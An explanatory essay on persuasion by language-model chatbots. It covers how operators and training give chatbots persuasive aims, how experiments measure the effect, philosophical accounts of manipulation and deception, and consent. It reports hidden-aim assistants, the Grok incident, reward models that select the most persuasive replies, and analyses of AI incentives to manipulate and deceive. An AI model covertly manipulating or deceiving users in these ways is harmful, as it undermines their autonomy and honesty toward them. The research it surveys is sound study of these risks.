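# Persuasion by language models: manipulation, user autonomy and consent

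## What persuasion by a chatbot is and how it is measured

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communication. Until recently only people did it. Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do it too, in ordinary typed conversation, and measuring how well they do it has become a field of research. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments on health advice, elections, shopping, conspiracy theories and charity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that it has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants.

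### How a persuasive aim gets into a chatbot

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using a body of writing that often runs to hundreds of billions of words, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). The model can then continue almost any passage plausibly, but it does not yet work well as a chatbot and may respond to a question with a list of further questions. To make it a chatbot, the developer post-trains it on example dialogues and, usually, on judgements of which replies are better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) post-trained a set of open models on 100,000 example conversations. Finally, the operator (whoever puts the model to use) places a block of instructions ahead of the conversation, called the system prompt, which users do not normally see.

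A persuasive aim can enter through the user, the operator or the training.

The simplest case is a user asking a chatbot to persuade them. Caddy (2026) did this in *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about things I strongly believe*, and knew throughout what the chatbot was trying to do.

An operator can write the aim into the system prompt, so the user may not know about it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue against a conspiracy theory in some conversations and for it in others, and only this instruction determined which side they argued. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant with a much less conspicuous aim. They instructed it to argue against each user's view of universal basic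 income, a regular state payment to everyone, but only where the subject came up naturally and at most once in a relevant session. An aim that nobody discloses to the target is called a hidden aim. Velez and colleagues point to a cruder case from May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to insert claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. They worry that a company could do the same thing more subtly.

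Training is a third way to make a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the other, they trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the reader's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. On open models, the reward model added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect, while imitation had no measurable effect. A prompt still told the chatbot which side to take, so training in these experiments affected only how persuasively it argued.

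It is less clear whether ordinary training could accidentally teach a model to influence its users. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on AISI's research, raises the possibility that training on people's short-term preferences selects for influence over them. If that happens, an auditor will not find evidence of it in the system prompt.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

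An energy supplier might use a chatbot on its website to move customers to a fixed-price tariff. If the chatbot shows a customer their last two years of bills under that tariff and another, it is using rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence the person can inspect and reject. If it falsely says that the other tariff closes on Friday, that is deception, which deliberately causes a false belief. Refusing to restore the customer's supply until they sign is coercion, which takes options away. Listing the fixed tariff first, with its box already ticked, is a nudge, because the layout favours one option but leaves every option open. If the chatbot asks what sort of parent would gamble with a child's heating, most people would call that manipulation, meaning influence that gets around or degrades a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

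Writers disagree about how persuasion, manipulation and deception are related. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses "persuasion" only for changing minds with reasons, which excludes manipulation. The broader usage suits the experiments better, because they count any change of mind, however the chatbot brought it about. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant who changed their mind may have responded to a good argument, a manipulative one, or both.

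They also separate process harm, the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, from outcome harm, the damage done by what that person comes to believe or do. The parent who signs out of guilt and then happens to save money has suffered process harm but not outcome harm.

### What a conversation adds

Unlike a television advert, which gives everyone the same message, a chatbot can ask a customer what is holding them back, answer that objection and try another argument if the answer doesn't persuade them. Rivals, journalists and regulators can watch an advert and reply to it, but normally only the user and the company have a record of a chatbot conversation. Once the system is running, each extra conversation costs the operator almost nothing. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) attribute the new risk of generative AI to two of its features, reciprocal exchange and prolonged interaction.

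The amount of text also matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between chatbots and champion debaters. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The chatbots averaged 294 words and began replying in under a second.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed harmless questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to persuade a machine whose opinions they take to be fixed.

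In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared a conversation with a 200-word message written by the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% with another. Noels and colleagues list smaller experiments that found no such advantage, including one in which a six-turn chat did no better than a single generic message. The 2025 experiments deserve more weight because they were larger, but they covered British political issues, and the result may not carry over to every subject. Chatbots can generate text cheaply, but people still have to be persuaded to chat. Noels and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots persuade voters about as well as video adverts per person reached, but are currently harder to scale than broadcasting because of the expense of getting voters to take part.

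### The standard experiment

Researchers can test some things without recruiting anyone, such as whether a model's replies contain arguments that look persuasive. But how well an argument works depends on who reads it and what they already thought, so Gausen calls randomised trials with people the gold standard.

Most of these trials follow much the same plan, and the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues are a good example. They recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a consent form, received one political issue at random and rated their agreement with statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned participants to different conditions. In the main conditions, participants had a typed conversation with a model instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive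 conversation. Participants had to complete at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. On average, they completed seven turns, which took nine minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again, and the researchers explained the study's purpose.

Random assignment is the main reason these experiments can show cause and effect. With enough people, it makes the groups alike in age, politics, stubbornness and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the difference in treatment is the likely cause.

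Dropouts can bias the measured effect of a persuasive chat. If annoyed participants abandon the chat, those who remain will look more persuaded than the original group was. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants in the 2025 experiments left after assignment. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reran their analysis assuming that none of those who left had changed their minds, and the main results held.

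### Reading the numbers

The commonest measure is the percentage-point shift. Suppose 2,000 people rate the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre", and the average is 45 out of 100. Half of them talk to a chatbot that argues for the charge. The other half talk to a chatbot about something else. Afterwards the first group averages 56 and the second 47. The shift is the gap between the groups:

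56 − 47 = 9 percentage points

Ratings rose by 11 points in the first group and by 2 in the control group, which heard no arguments for the charge, so the estimated effect of the chatbot's arguments is 9 points. In practice, researchers also adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

An average shift of nine points could come from everyone moving nine points or from one person in ten moving ninety, so it doesn't mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. Velez and colleagues report one effect in several units. A single openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers usually vary. That came to 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 100. They also treated one of their three questions, on a payment of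 $1,500 a month, as a ballot, counting support as a yes and anything else as a no. On this measure, the same conversation moved the yes vote by 21 percentage points. Both 12 and 21 are fair descriptions and both are called percentage points, so it helps to check which scale a headline figure uses.

For actions with a yes-or-no answer, such as signing a petition, some researchers report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who did it divided by the number who did not. Say that 300 of the 1,000 people who heard the case for the charge sign a petition, against 200 of the 1,000 in the control group:

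- odds after the persuasive chat: 300 ÷ 700 = 0.43
- odds in the control group: 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25
- odds ratio: 0.43 ÷ 0.25 = 1.7

An odds ratio of 1.0 means no difference, and a ratio below 1.0 means that the chat made people less likely to sign. Here, a ratio of 1.7 corresponds to a 50% increase in signatures, from 200 to 300, though readers often take it to mean 70%. The increase for a given odds ratio depends heavily on the starting level. If only 2% of the control group had signed, the same ratio would have meant a rise to about 3.4%.

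The meaning of a result also depends on the comparison group. In the trials by Akbulut and colleagues, that group read information cards that favoured one side. An odds ratio of 1.0 in their results therefore means that the chatbot had as much effect as the one-sided cards, not that it had no effect.

### Why the control group talks about cats

Many researchers give the control group a conversation on a topic unrelated to the issue. Velez and colleagues chose impressions of autumn. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, the control topics included firefighters and the merits of cats and dogs.

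People who answer the same question twice may change their answer because they have had ten minutes to think, because they are tired, or because the chatbot itself made an impression on them. The last of these was an especially serious problem in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), because half of its twelve policy topics concerned AI chatbots, and a pleasant conversation on any subject might have changed what participants thought of chatbots. The researchers therefore had a quarter of the participants talk about travel, so that any effect of merely chatting would show up in that group too.

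In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants made some decisions without a chat, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to a more sycophantic one, which was more inclined to flatter and agree with them. The two chatbots differed only in their system prompts, so a difference between their results suggests an effect of the prompt rather than of chatting itself.

Even with a control chat, participants who notice that the chatbot is pushing a view may report a changed opinion to please the researchers. Researchers can partly check for this by asking again much later. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their 2026 participants after five to ten months and still found some effect, which they consider hard to explain by politeness.

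Before collecting data, researchers can preregister a study by filing a dated plan that states what they expect, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. This guards against building a paper around a chance result, since a team that measures twenty outcomes can expect about one to pass the usual test of significance by luck. Researchers may still explore their data afterwards if they label the results as exploratory. Velez and colleagues, for example, say they devised the ballot calculation behind the 21-point figure after the fact. Preregistration does not address whether paid volunteers are typical of the public or whether their ratings predict how they vote.

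It also cannot fix the limitation that Velez and colleagues stress most. The standard experiment measures how persuasive a chatbot is in a conversation that researchers have paid for, not how often people would have such conversations on their own. If they rarely would, a large laboratory effect could be small in daily life. Familiarity and repeated contact could instead increase the effect.

With these tools, researchers can establish that a chatbot changed people's minds and by how much. It is harder to determine where manipulation begins, because the same nine-point shift can come from evidence or from guilt. It is also harder to determine whether a chatbot persuades better when it models what its target believes and wants, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, and what protects the people it talks to.

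## Philosophical accounts of when persuasion becomes manipulation

Until recently, philosophers rarely studied everyday manipulation for its own sake, and they still disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to convince her with reasons. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People call all of these tactics manipulation. A good definition would explain what they have in common and exclude both honest argument and force.

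Calling something manipulation does not settle whether it is wrong. Suppose Tonya has planted a bomb and Irving, an interrogator, tricks her into revealing where it is. He has manipulated her, but few people would say he should have let the bomb go off. Many philosophers therefore hold that manipulation is wrong unless something cancels or outweighs the wrong.

### Getting around a person's reason

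One familiar view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would fit this view if it worked as people imagine, with a cinema flashing "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice and the audience buying some without thinking about it. Real tactics rarely work this way. Tonya, for example, notices that she feels guilty, thinks about it and gives in.

Defenders of the view therefore tend to add that a manipulator may also subvert reason, that is, make it work badly. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a ninety-year-old woman who wants a scarce and expensive treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. Nine in ten patients survive the treatment. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients die, and she decides that it is too risky. She did think about her choice, but she based it on the wording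 rather than the odds.

Gorin believes that the view is false even with this addition. In his most interesting argument, Candidate Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, which she knows will not win her an election. She asks polling experts what voters want, adopts the most popular position on every other issue, argues persuasively for those positions and wins. She then pushes through environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that her popular policies were also the right ones. Her voters had good reasons for their choice and acted on them, yet she still seems to have manipulated them. She chose her arguments because they would work, and it didn't matter to her whether they were good.

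A defender could reply that Green's voters reasoned on poor information, because they did not know what she most wanted to do in office. That reply is harder to make to another of Gorin's cases. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and, to earn your trust, tells you only the truth and gives you sensible advice until then. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. If you later read about the plan in his diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you for two months, although everything he told you was true and trusting him did you no harm.

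Defining manipulation as any influence that is not strictly rational is too broad. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may sway smokers without telling them anything new, and a smart suit may impress people even though it is poor evidence of what the wearer is usually like, but neither is obviously manipulation.

If a persuader can use good arguments manipulatively, as in Gorin's cases, people who check chatbots by reading their conversations cannot rule out manipulation just by finding that every claim is true and every inference is sound.

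### Tricks and pressure

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the decision. The standards are the manipulator's own, just as a liar says what he believes to be false. The usual example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who knowingly leads Othello into false beliefs and groundless jealousy. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this trickery account the most influential one.

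The trickery account covers many guilt trips, because the guilt is often excessive, but it has trouble with plain pressure. Klenk imagines a husband, a terrible cook, who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. He isn't trying to give her a false belief, and her alarm is reasonable. Klenk also describes a school cafeteria manager who wants pupils to eat well and arranges the food so that they choose the healthy dishes. The manager isn't trying to get them to make a mistake.

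In Noggle's revised account from 2025, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a manipulator gets someone to make a mistake of any kind, including acting against their own better judgement. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging, while still thinking it a bad idea, has made that kind of mistake. It is less clear that the wife has made a mistake, because eating a bad lunch may be sensible if her husband means what he says.

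Other philosophers focus on pressure. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent, described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. Faden, Beauchamp and King placed such cases between rational persuasion and coercion because the patient could refuse, but only with difficulty. Pressure cannot account for all manipulation, since Iago mostly manipulates people without it, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

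Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects to defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure, because this leaves unexplained what the forms have in common. He also worries that a safeguard such as a disclaimer may work against one form but not another. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, does without a strict definition. He thinks that cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary around them.

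### Influence the target cannot see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become so. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses troubling cases such as adverts aimed at vulnerable teenagers and the psychological profiling of voters.

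Sunstein's *Manipulation* gives another good case for this account. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words, altering 689,003 users' feeds in all. Its researchers looked at whether the mood of the users' own posts changed. A reader cannot tell from a feed which posts are missing. Users of a chatbot with a hidden aim, such as the assistant that Velez and colleagues built, are in a similar position.

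The view that manipulation is hidden by definition fits poorly with cases where people can see exactly what someone is doing to them. Targets of nagging and guilt trips usually know what the other person wants. Buyers at a house viewing may smell freshly baked cookies, realise why the agent baked them and still like the house more. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that this definition makes training victims to spot manipulation the natural remedy, whereas he thinks regulators should concentrate on the perpetrators.

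It is also hard to say what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. With a chatbot, it might be the operator's goal, the psychological mechanism, or the fact that a machine wrote the text. If hiding that last fact were enough, every email that influenced its reader without disclosing that an AI wrote it would be manipulative.

Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that a person can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so researchers who think a technology reduces autonomy need to test whether it does.

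### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal focuses on what manipulators neglect rather than what they want. They choose a method because it works, not because it would reveal reasons to the other person. Suppose a fraudster texts a parent while posing as a child in distress. The trickery account calls this manipulation because the fraudster is trying to create a false belief, while Klenk calls it manipulation because the fraudster uses whatever will bring in the money. On his account, Green also manipulates her voters, even though her arguments were good, because she picked them for their effect.

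The account works best in cases where nobody meant to trick anyone. Klenk gives the example of software that shows visitors to an online shop different versions of a page and automatically adopts the most effective one. That version may mislead customers or wear them down, although the shop's owner never asked for this and may not know about it.

The weakness of Klenk's account is that people often choose what works without giving much thought to reasons. Klenk himself mentions dressing up for a job interview as influence that does not look like manipulation, but applicants wear suits largely because suits make a good impression. He could answer that a suit does reveal a reason, since it shows that the applicant takes the job seriously. The account would then depend heavily on what counts as revealing a reason, which Klenk accepts needs more work.

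### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Noggle's 1996 definition requires an intention, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. Often this disagreement does not matter, because a person's intention can satisfy the definition. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for an intention: the designers, the product, the user, and effects that someone should have foreseen, as in negligence law. If a company writes "sell as many bottles as possible" into a system prompt, the company has an intention. But if a model picks up a kind of influence by accident in training, there may be nobody who intended it.

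People, too, can manipulate without a clear plan. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who makes relatives who neglect her feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents, without consciously intending to. Unlike a web-page optimiser, however, Joan has a mind and motives. Some philosophers conclude that machines manipulate only in a looser sense of the word.

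*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what, and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person. Imagine a system that picks a post for a user each day and receives a reward when the user engages with it. Today's post also affects what the user will be like tomorrow:

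post today → user's state tomorrow → reward tomorrow

The system gains nothing from making the user easier to engage later if developers train it on today's reward alone, but it can gain if they train it to maximise the total over many days. Carroll and colleagues think chatbots trained on human approval probably have a similar incentive to win approval by any means, such as sounding authoritative when they are wrong.

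Carroll and colleagues define a system as having intent if its behaviour can be understood as planning towards an objective, whether or not the system is conscious. One way to test for intent is to change the consequences of a behaviour and see whether the system adapts. If a sales chatbot stops flattering customers once flattery no longer leads to sales, it was probably using flattery to sell.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm can mean that the person would have been better off without the influence. Both are hard to measure. People may say that a system influenced them because a researcher asked. To judge harm, researchers must decide how someone's opinions would have developed without the influence, and any answer will be politically contentious.

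Carroll and colleagues do not combine the axes into a definition, because they see problems with every combination. A definition that leaves out intent counts a system as a manipulator even if it used a harmful trick only once, by chance, while trying things at random. A definition that includes intent requires regulators to measure it, and there is no agreed way to do so. A rule against all intentional influence would cover a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn.

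Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, assesses deception, a concept close to manipulation, in two steps. A model can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Models that meet this condition are then graded on skill, inclination to deceive and awareness of their situation, among other things. This avoids an all-or-nothing verdict, but applying the account still requires deciding when a model has goals of its own.

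Klenk avoids that question by looking at what a method of influence is for. If a system's replies function to produce sales rather than to reveal reasons, it can be manipulative without intending anything. He suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Researchers could approximate this comparison by giving the same model one system prompt to sell and another to inform.

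In 2024, Klenk treated chatbots tuned for influence as a future possibility. A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues had built one with their reward model. On the indifference account, choosing replies by their predicted effect looks manipulative even when the chosen reply contains only accurate, relevant facts. That may be a reason to doubt the account. Klenk himself sees a risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for distinguishing legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

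### Judging by what a person would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, drops intention altogether. If an AI system can persuade voters to support an authoritarian, he argues, it is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. His definition, in a paper that later appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, compares people's choices with the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in these conditions after

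- seeing all the publicly available information that is relevant to the choice, and
- having enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is.

The conditions are semi-ideal because Tarsney does not assume that the person reasons well. He wants conditions that researchers could roughly reproduce with real people.

A statement is manipulative, on this definition, if it tends to make someone choose an option that they would regard, from that better-informed position, as worse than what they would otherwise have chosen. It is deceptive if it tends to move their belief further away from the one they would endorse. Say that a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that a supplement will help her sleep, and that after reading all the trials she would put it at 50%. She starts 20 points away:

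50 − 30 = 20

If a chatbot persuades her that the chance is 90%, she ends up 40 points away, so what it told her was deceptive. If it persuades her that the chance is 65%, she ends up only 15 points away, so what it told her does not count as deceptive, even if it exaggerated.

Tarsney's test refers to what people would endorse rather than what is good for them, because he does not want AI systems to mislead people for their own benefit. A chatbot that exaggerates the short-term benefits of exercise deceives its users even if they become healthier. If the test were what is really good for people, developers or regulators would have to decide what that is, and AI systems would promote their answer.

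The drawback of Tarsney's definition is that the method of influence no longer matters in itself. If a guilt trip gets a man to visit his mother, and he would endorse the visit on reflection, the definition does not count the guilt trip as manipulative, though many people would. It does count a chatbot's accidental recommendation of the wrong train, because the passenger is led to a choice he would reject. Both results are easier to accept if the purpose is to prevent damage rather than to assign blame. Tarsney's definition is largely about outcome harm, whereas the older accounts are mostly about process harm.

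This standard would also be laborious to apply. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model would take thousands of hours of human work, because researchers would have to compare what people chose at first, what they chose after talking to the AI and what they endorsed after proper study, for many people and many subjects. He would give most of this work to other AI systems trained to detect misleading statements.

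### Four ways to sell a sleep supplement

A man tells a shop's chatbot that he is sleeping badly. The maker of a sleep supplement pays the shop for every bottle the chatbot sells. Trials show a small benefit for some people. Suppose that this man would not buy the supplement if the chatbot did not mention it, and that he would also decide against it if he had all the trials in front of him and a free afternoon. The chatbot could recommend it in any of these ways:

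- Balanced: it summarises the evidence for and against, and names the sponsor.
- One-sided: it accurately describes only the favourable trials, and does not mention the sponsor.
- Guilt: it names the sponsor, then tells him that his wife has put up with his tossing and turning for months and that a capsule is the least he owes her.
- Flood: it names the sponsor, produces sixty true claims about the supplement in a few seconds, and asks whether to add a bottle to his basket.

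Is it manipulation?

| Account | Balanced | One-sided | Guilt | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | No | Arguable | Yes, on a loose reading | Probably |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is meant to be excessive | Yes, if he is meant to mistake quantity for quality |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | Only if it wears him down |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | No | Arguable |
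| Indifference to reasons | No, if the aim is to inform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Semi-ideal conditions | No | Yes, if it tends to sell | Yes, if it tends to sell | Yes, if it tends to sell |
| Four axes | No | Probably | Probably not, if he sees what it is doing | Depends on what he notices |

The balanced pitch is not manipulative on any account, and none of the other pitches is manipulative on all of them. The main disagreement is about guilt, which is a clear case of manipulation if manipulation is a kind of pressure, but is too visible to count if manipulation must be hidden. Carroll and colleagues also think that covertness is probably necessary. They would call an influence coercion if the person is aware of it and does not assent to it, though coercion seems a strong term for a remark about a man's wife.

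Two of the verdicts would change if the facts behind the conversation were different. If the shop had tested all four pitches and chosen the balanced one only because it sold the most, that pitch would be manipulative on Klenk's indifference account, even with the same wording. And if the man would have bought the supplement after his free afternoon, none of the four pitches would be manipulative on Tarsney's definition, including the one about his wife. An auditor could recognise the guilt trip by reading the conversation, but applying Klenk's account would require knowing how the shop chose the pitch, and applying Tarsney's would require knowing what well-informed customers choose.

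A chatbot that gives a man sixty accurate claims in a few seconds is a hard case because most of these accounts were written with human persuaders in mind, and no salesperson could do the same. The man is free to check the claims, but he can't check them all before he has to answer. A long leaflet also contains more claims than most people will check, but its reader doesn't have to reply. Tarsney's definition is the only one here that explicitly includes time to think.

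### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

Tarsney thinks that AI should meet a higher standard than salespeople, who routinely use one-sided truths. For example, a car maker may advertise its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Tarsney argues that people can tolerate this because they expect it and allow for it, and because humans are similar enough in ability that nobody gains too much from mild deception.

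Tarsney thinks AI could change this. One company can hold millions of personalised conversations at once. Future systems may find very effective ways of misleading people without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. People may also come to trust AI assistants as blindly as Tarsney trusts his navigation app, which could easily steer him past a particular restaurant. He also cites Owain Evans and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that developers can monitor AI systems more cheaply than anyone can monitor people, so a strict rule might be enforceable for AI even if it is not for humans.

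The part of this argument about skill depends on the evidence. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) took the research of the time to suggest that AI was roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts. The chatbots that out-argued champion debaters in 2026 have weakened that reply, at least for typed conversations with people who have agreed to take part. But Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks with their stealthy assistant had little effect on people's views. McKenna still worries about persuasive AI, mainly because it may allow a few powerful actors to dominate.

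Scale and concentrated power are better grounds for a stricter standard, since they would matter even if a model were no more persuasive in each conversation than a good salesperson. But they are not unique to AI. A company with ten thousand call-centre workers reading from one script has some of the same power, while a hobbyist's chatbot with twenty users has hardly any. The argument therefore supports a stricter standard for anyone who persuades on a very large scale, which will often include the operators of AI systems. It gives less support to a rule that treats a sentence differently just because a model wrote it.

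How broadly manipulation can be defined also depends on the consequences for a system that falls short. Tarsney wants AI-written content to carry notes from an independent checking system, rather than a ban on one-sided AI marketing. He also wants publishers to disclose which model they used, the prompt and the unedited output. If a verdict were wrong, the company would receive an unwelcome note rather than a fine, so a broad definition does less damage. With heavy penalties, a definition that includes honest mistakes would be much harder to defend.

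Even as a basis for labels, Tarsney's definition leaves out consent. Some users, like Caddy, ask a chatbot to persuade them. Others may want the most one-sided case for a view to prepare for a debate. If that case tends to move them away from the choice they would endorse with full information, it is manipulative on Tarsney's definition, even though they asked for it. Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion if the users understood the influence and meaningfully assented to it.

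## Consent to being persuaded, and a field experiment run without it

A person who asks a chatbot for a one-sided argument, as Caddy did, has agreed to hear one, but may not have agreed to everything the chatbot then does. Most of the rules for judging consent come from medicine and research. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* traces them to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazis who had experimented on prisoners. The Code requires that people have the legal capacity to consent and can choose freely, without force or fraud. Ethicists now usually ask that people be informed, understand what they are told, agree voluntarily and be able to withdraw.

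Take the energy supplier whose chatbot tries to move customers to a fixed tariff.

- **Information.** Customers need to know that the chatbot has an aim, what the aim is and who benefits. A notice that they are talking to an AI tells them none of this. If a model picked up an aim by accident in training, the supplier may not know about it either, and then nobody can disclose it.
- **Understanding.** A customer may read that the assistant "promotes our products" and still take its comparison of tariffs as neutral. The supplier could check by asking a sample of customers what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.
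- **Voluntariness.** Customers must be able to refuse without losing something they need. If the chatbot is the only way to report a power cut, putting up with its sales talk is not agreement.
- **Withdrawal.** Customers can close the chat, but they can't hand back a changed opinion, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of the effect lasts for months. The right to leave therefore protects people less from persuasion than from, say, a course of tablets, and what they know beforehand matters more.

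### What a person has agreed to

The man who asked a shop's chatbot about his poor sleep could agree to several different things:

- the service: chatting to the shop's assistant
- the aim: letting it try to sell him a supplement
- the method: hearing only about the favourable trials, or being made to feel guilty about his wife
- the use of personal data: letting it search his past orders for signs of what worries him.

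He can agree to any of these without agreeing to the ones below it. Ticking a box under the terms of service is good evidence that he accepted the service, but weak evidence that he agreed to the rest.

Consent to the use of data can matter even when the data are public, though people often assume otherwise. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose authors reported having ethical approval but retracted it after complaints from the community they had studied. Combining a hundred of a person's public posts to guess their ethnicity and politics is also different from reading one, because the person may never have chosen to reveal either.

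### Three hard cases

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to talk her out of smoking and tells it to say whatever it takes. She has clearly agreed to the aim, and she can reasonably agree to some harsh methods, such as graphic descriptions or reminders of what she promised her children. It is less clear that she can agree to be lied to, because she can't know in advance which false beliefs she will end up with, and she may rely on them in other decisions, such as whether to see a doctor about a cough.

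Suppose a woman has asked a chatbot to help her quit smoking, and at eleven one night she wants a cigarette and tells it to stop. If it carries on, she can no longer withdraw her consent, but cancelling the whole programme would ignore the reason she asked for help. A sensibly designed chatbot would stop talking at once and ask her in the morning whether she still wants to quit.

A chatbot might persuade a user to consent to more persuasion, for example by switching on a "coaching mode" that allows it to press harder. That consent can still be valid, as it can when a doctor persuades a patient to have an operation. It depends on how the chatbot got the user to agree. If it used the same pressure that the coaching mode was supposed to authorise, it needed permission before it started. Spending a day away from the chatbot before deciding would help, though less so if months of conversation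 had already shaped what the user wanted.

Some methods of persuasion would stop working if they were disclosed. A customer who is told "I am about to flatter you so that you will buy this" is unlikely to buy. In commerce, that is usually a good reason not to use the method, because it suggests that customers would object if they knew. Disclosing that the persuader is a machine seems to reduce its influence much less. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment with 955 people in which a chatbot's factual arguments weakened dubious beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI.

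Researchers have a better excuse for secrecy, and they can limit it. Velez and colleagues, who used an assistant that covertly argued about basic income, told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. The participants had therefore agreed to possible persuasion without knowing its subject.

### Graff's argument about a person's own reasons

Consent normally involves someone who asks for it, and with a recommendation algorithm, no one obviously fills that role. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) imagines Alice scrolling through social media one evening. She sees photographs of her friends at parties, starts to feel dissatisfied with her own life, then sees an advert for concert tickets and buys two. The algorithm had learned that people like her click on such adverts after seeing such photographs.

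Perhaps nobody at the company intended or foresaw this, so Graff proposes an account that doesn't require a manipulator. Online influence is wrong, in this account, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain, unless something outweighs the wrong. Graff compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong whether or not a particular person develops cancer.

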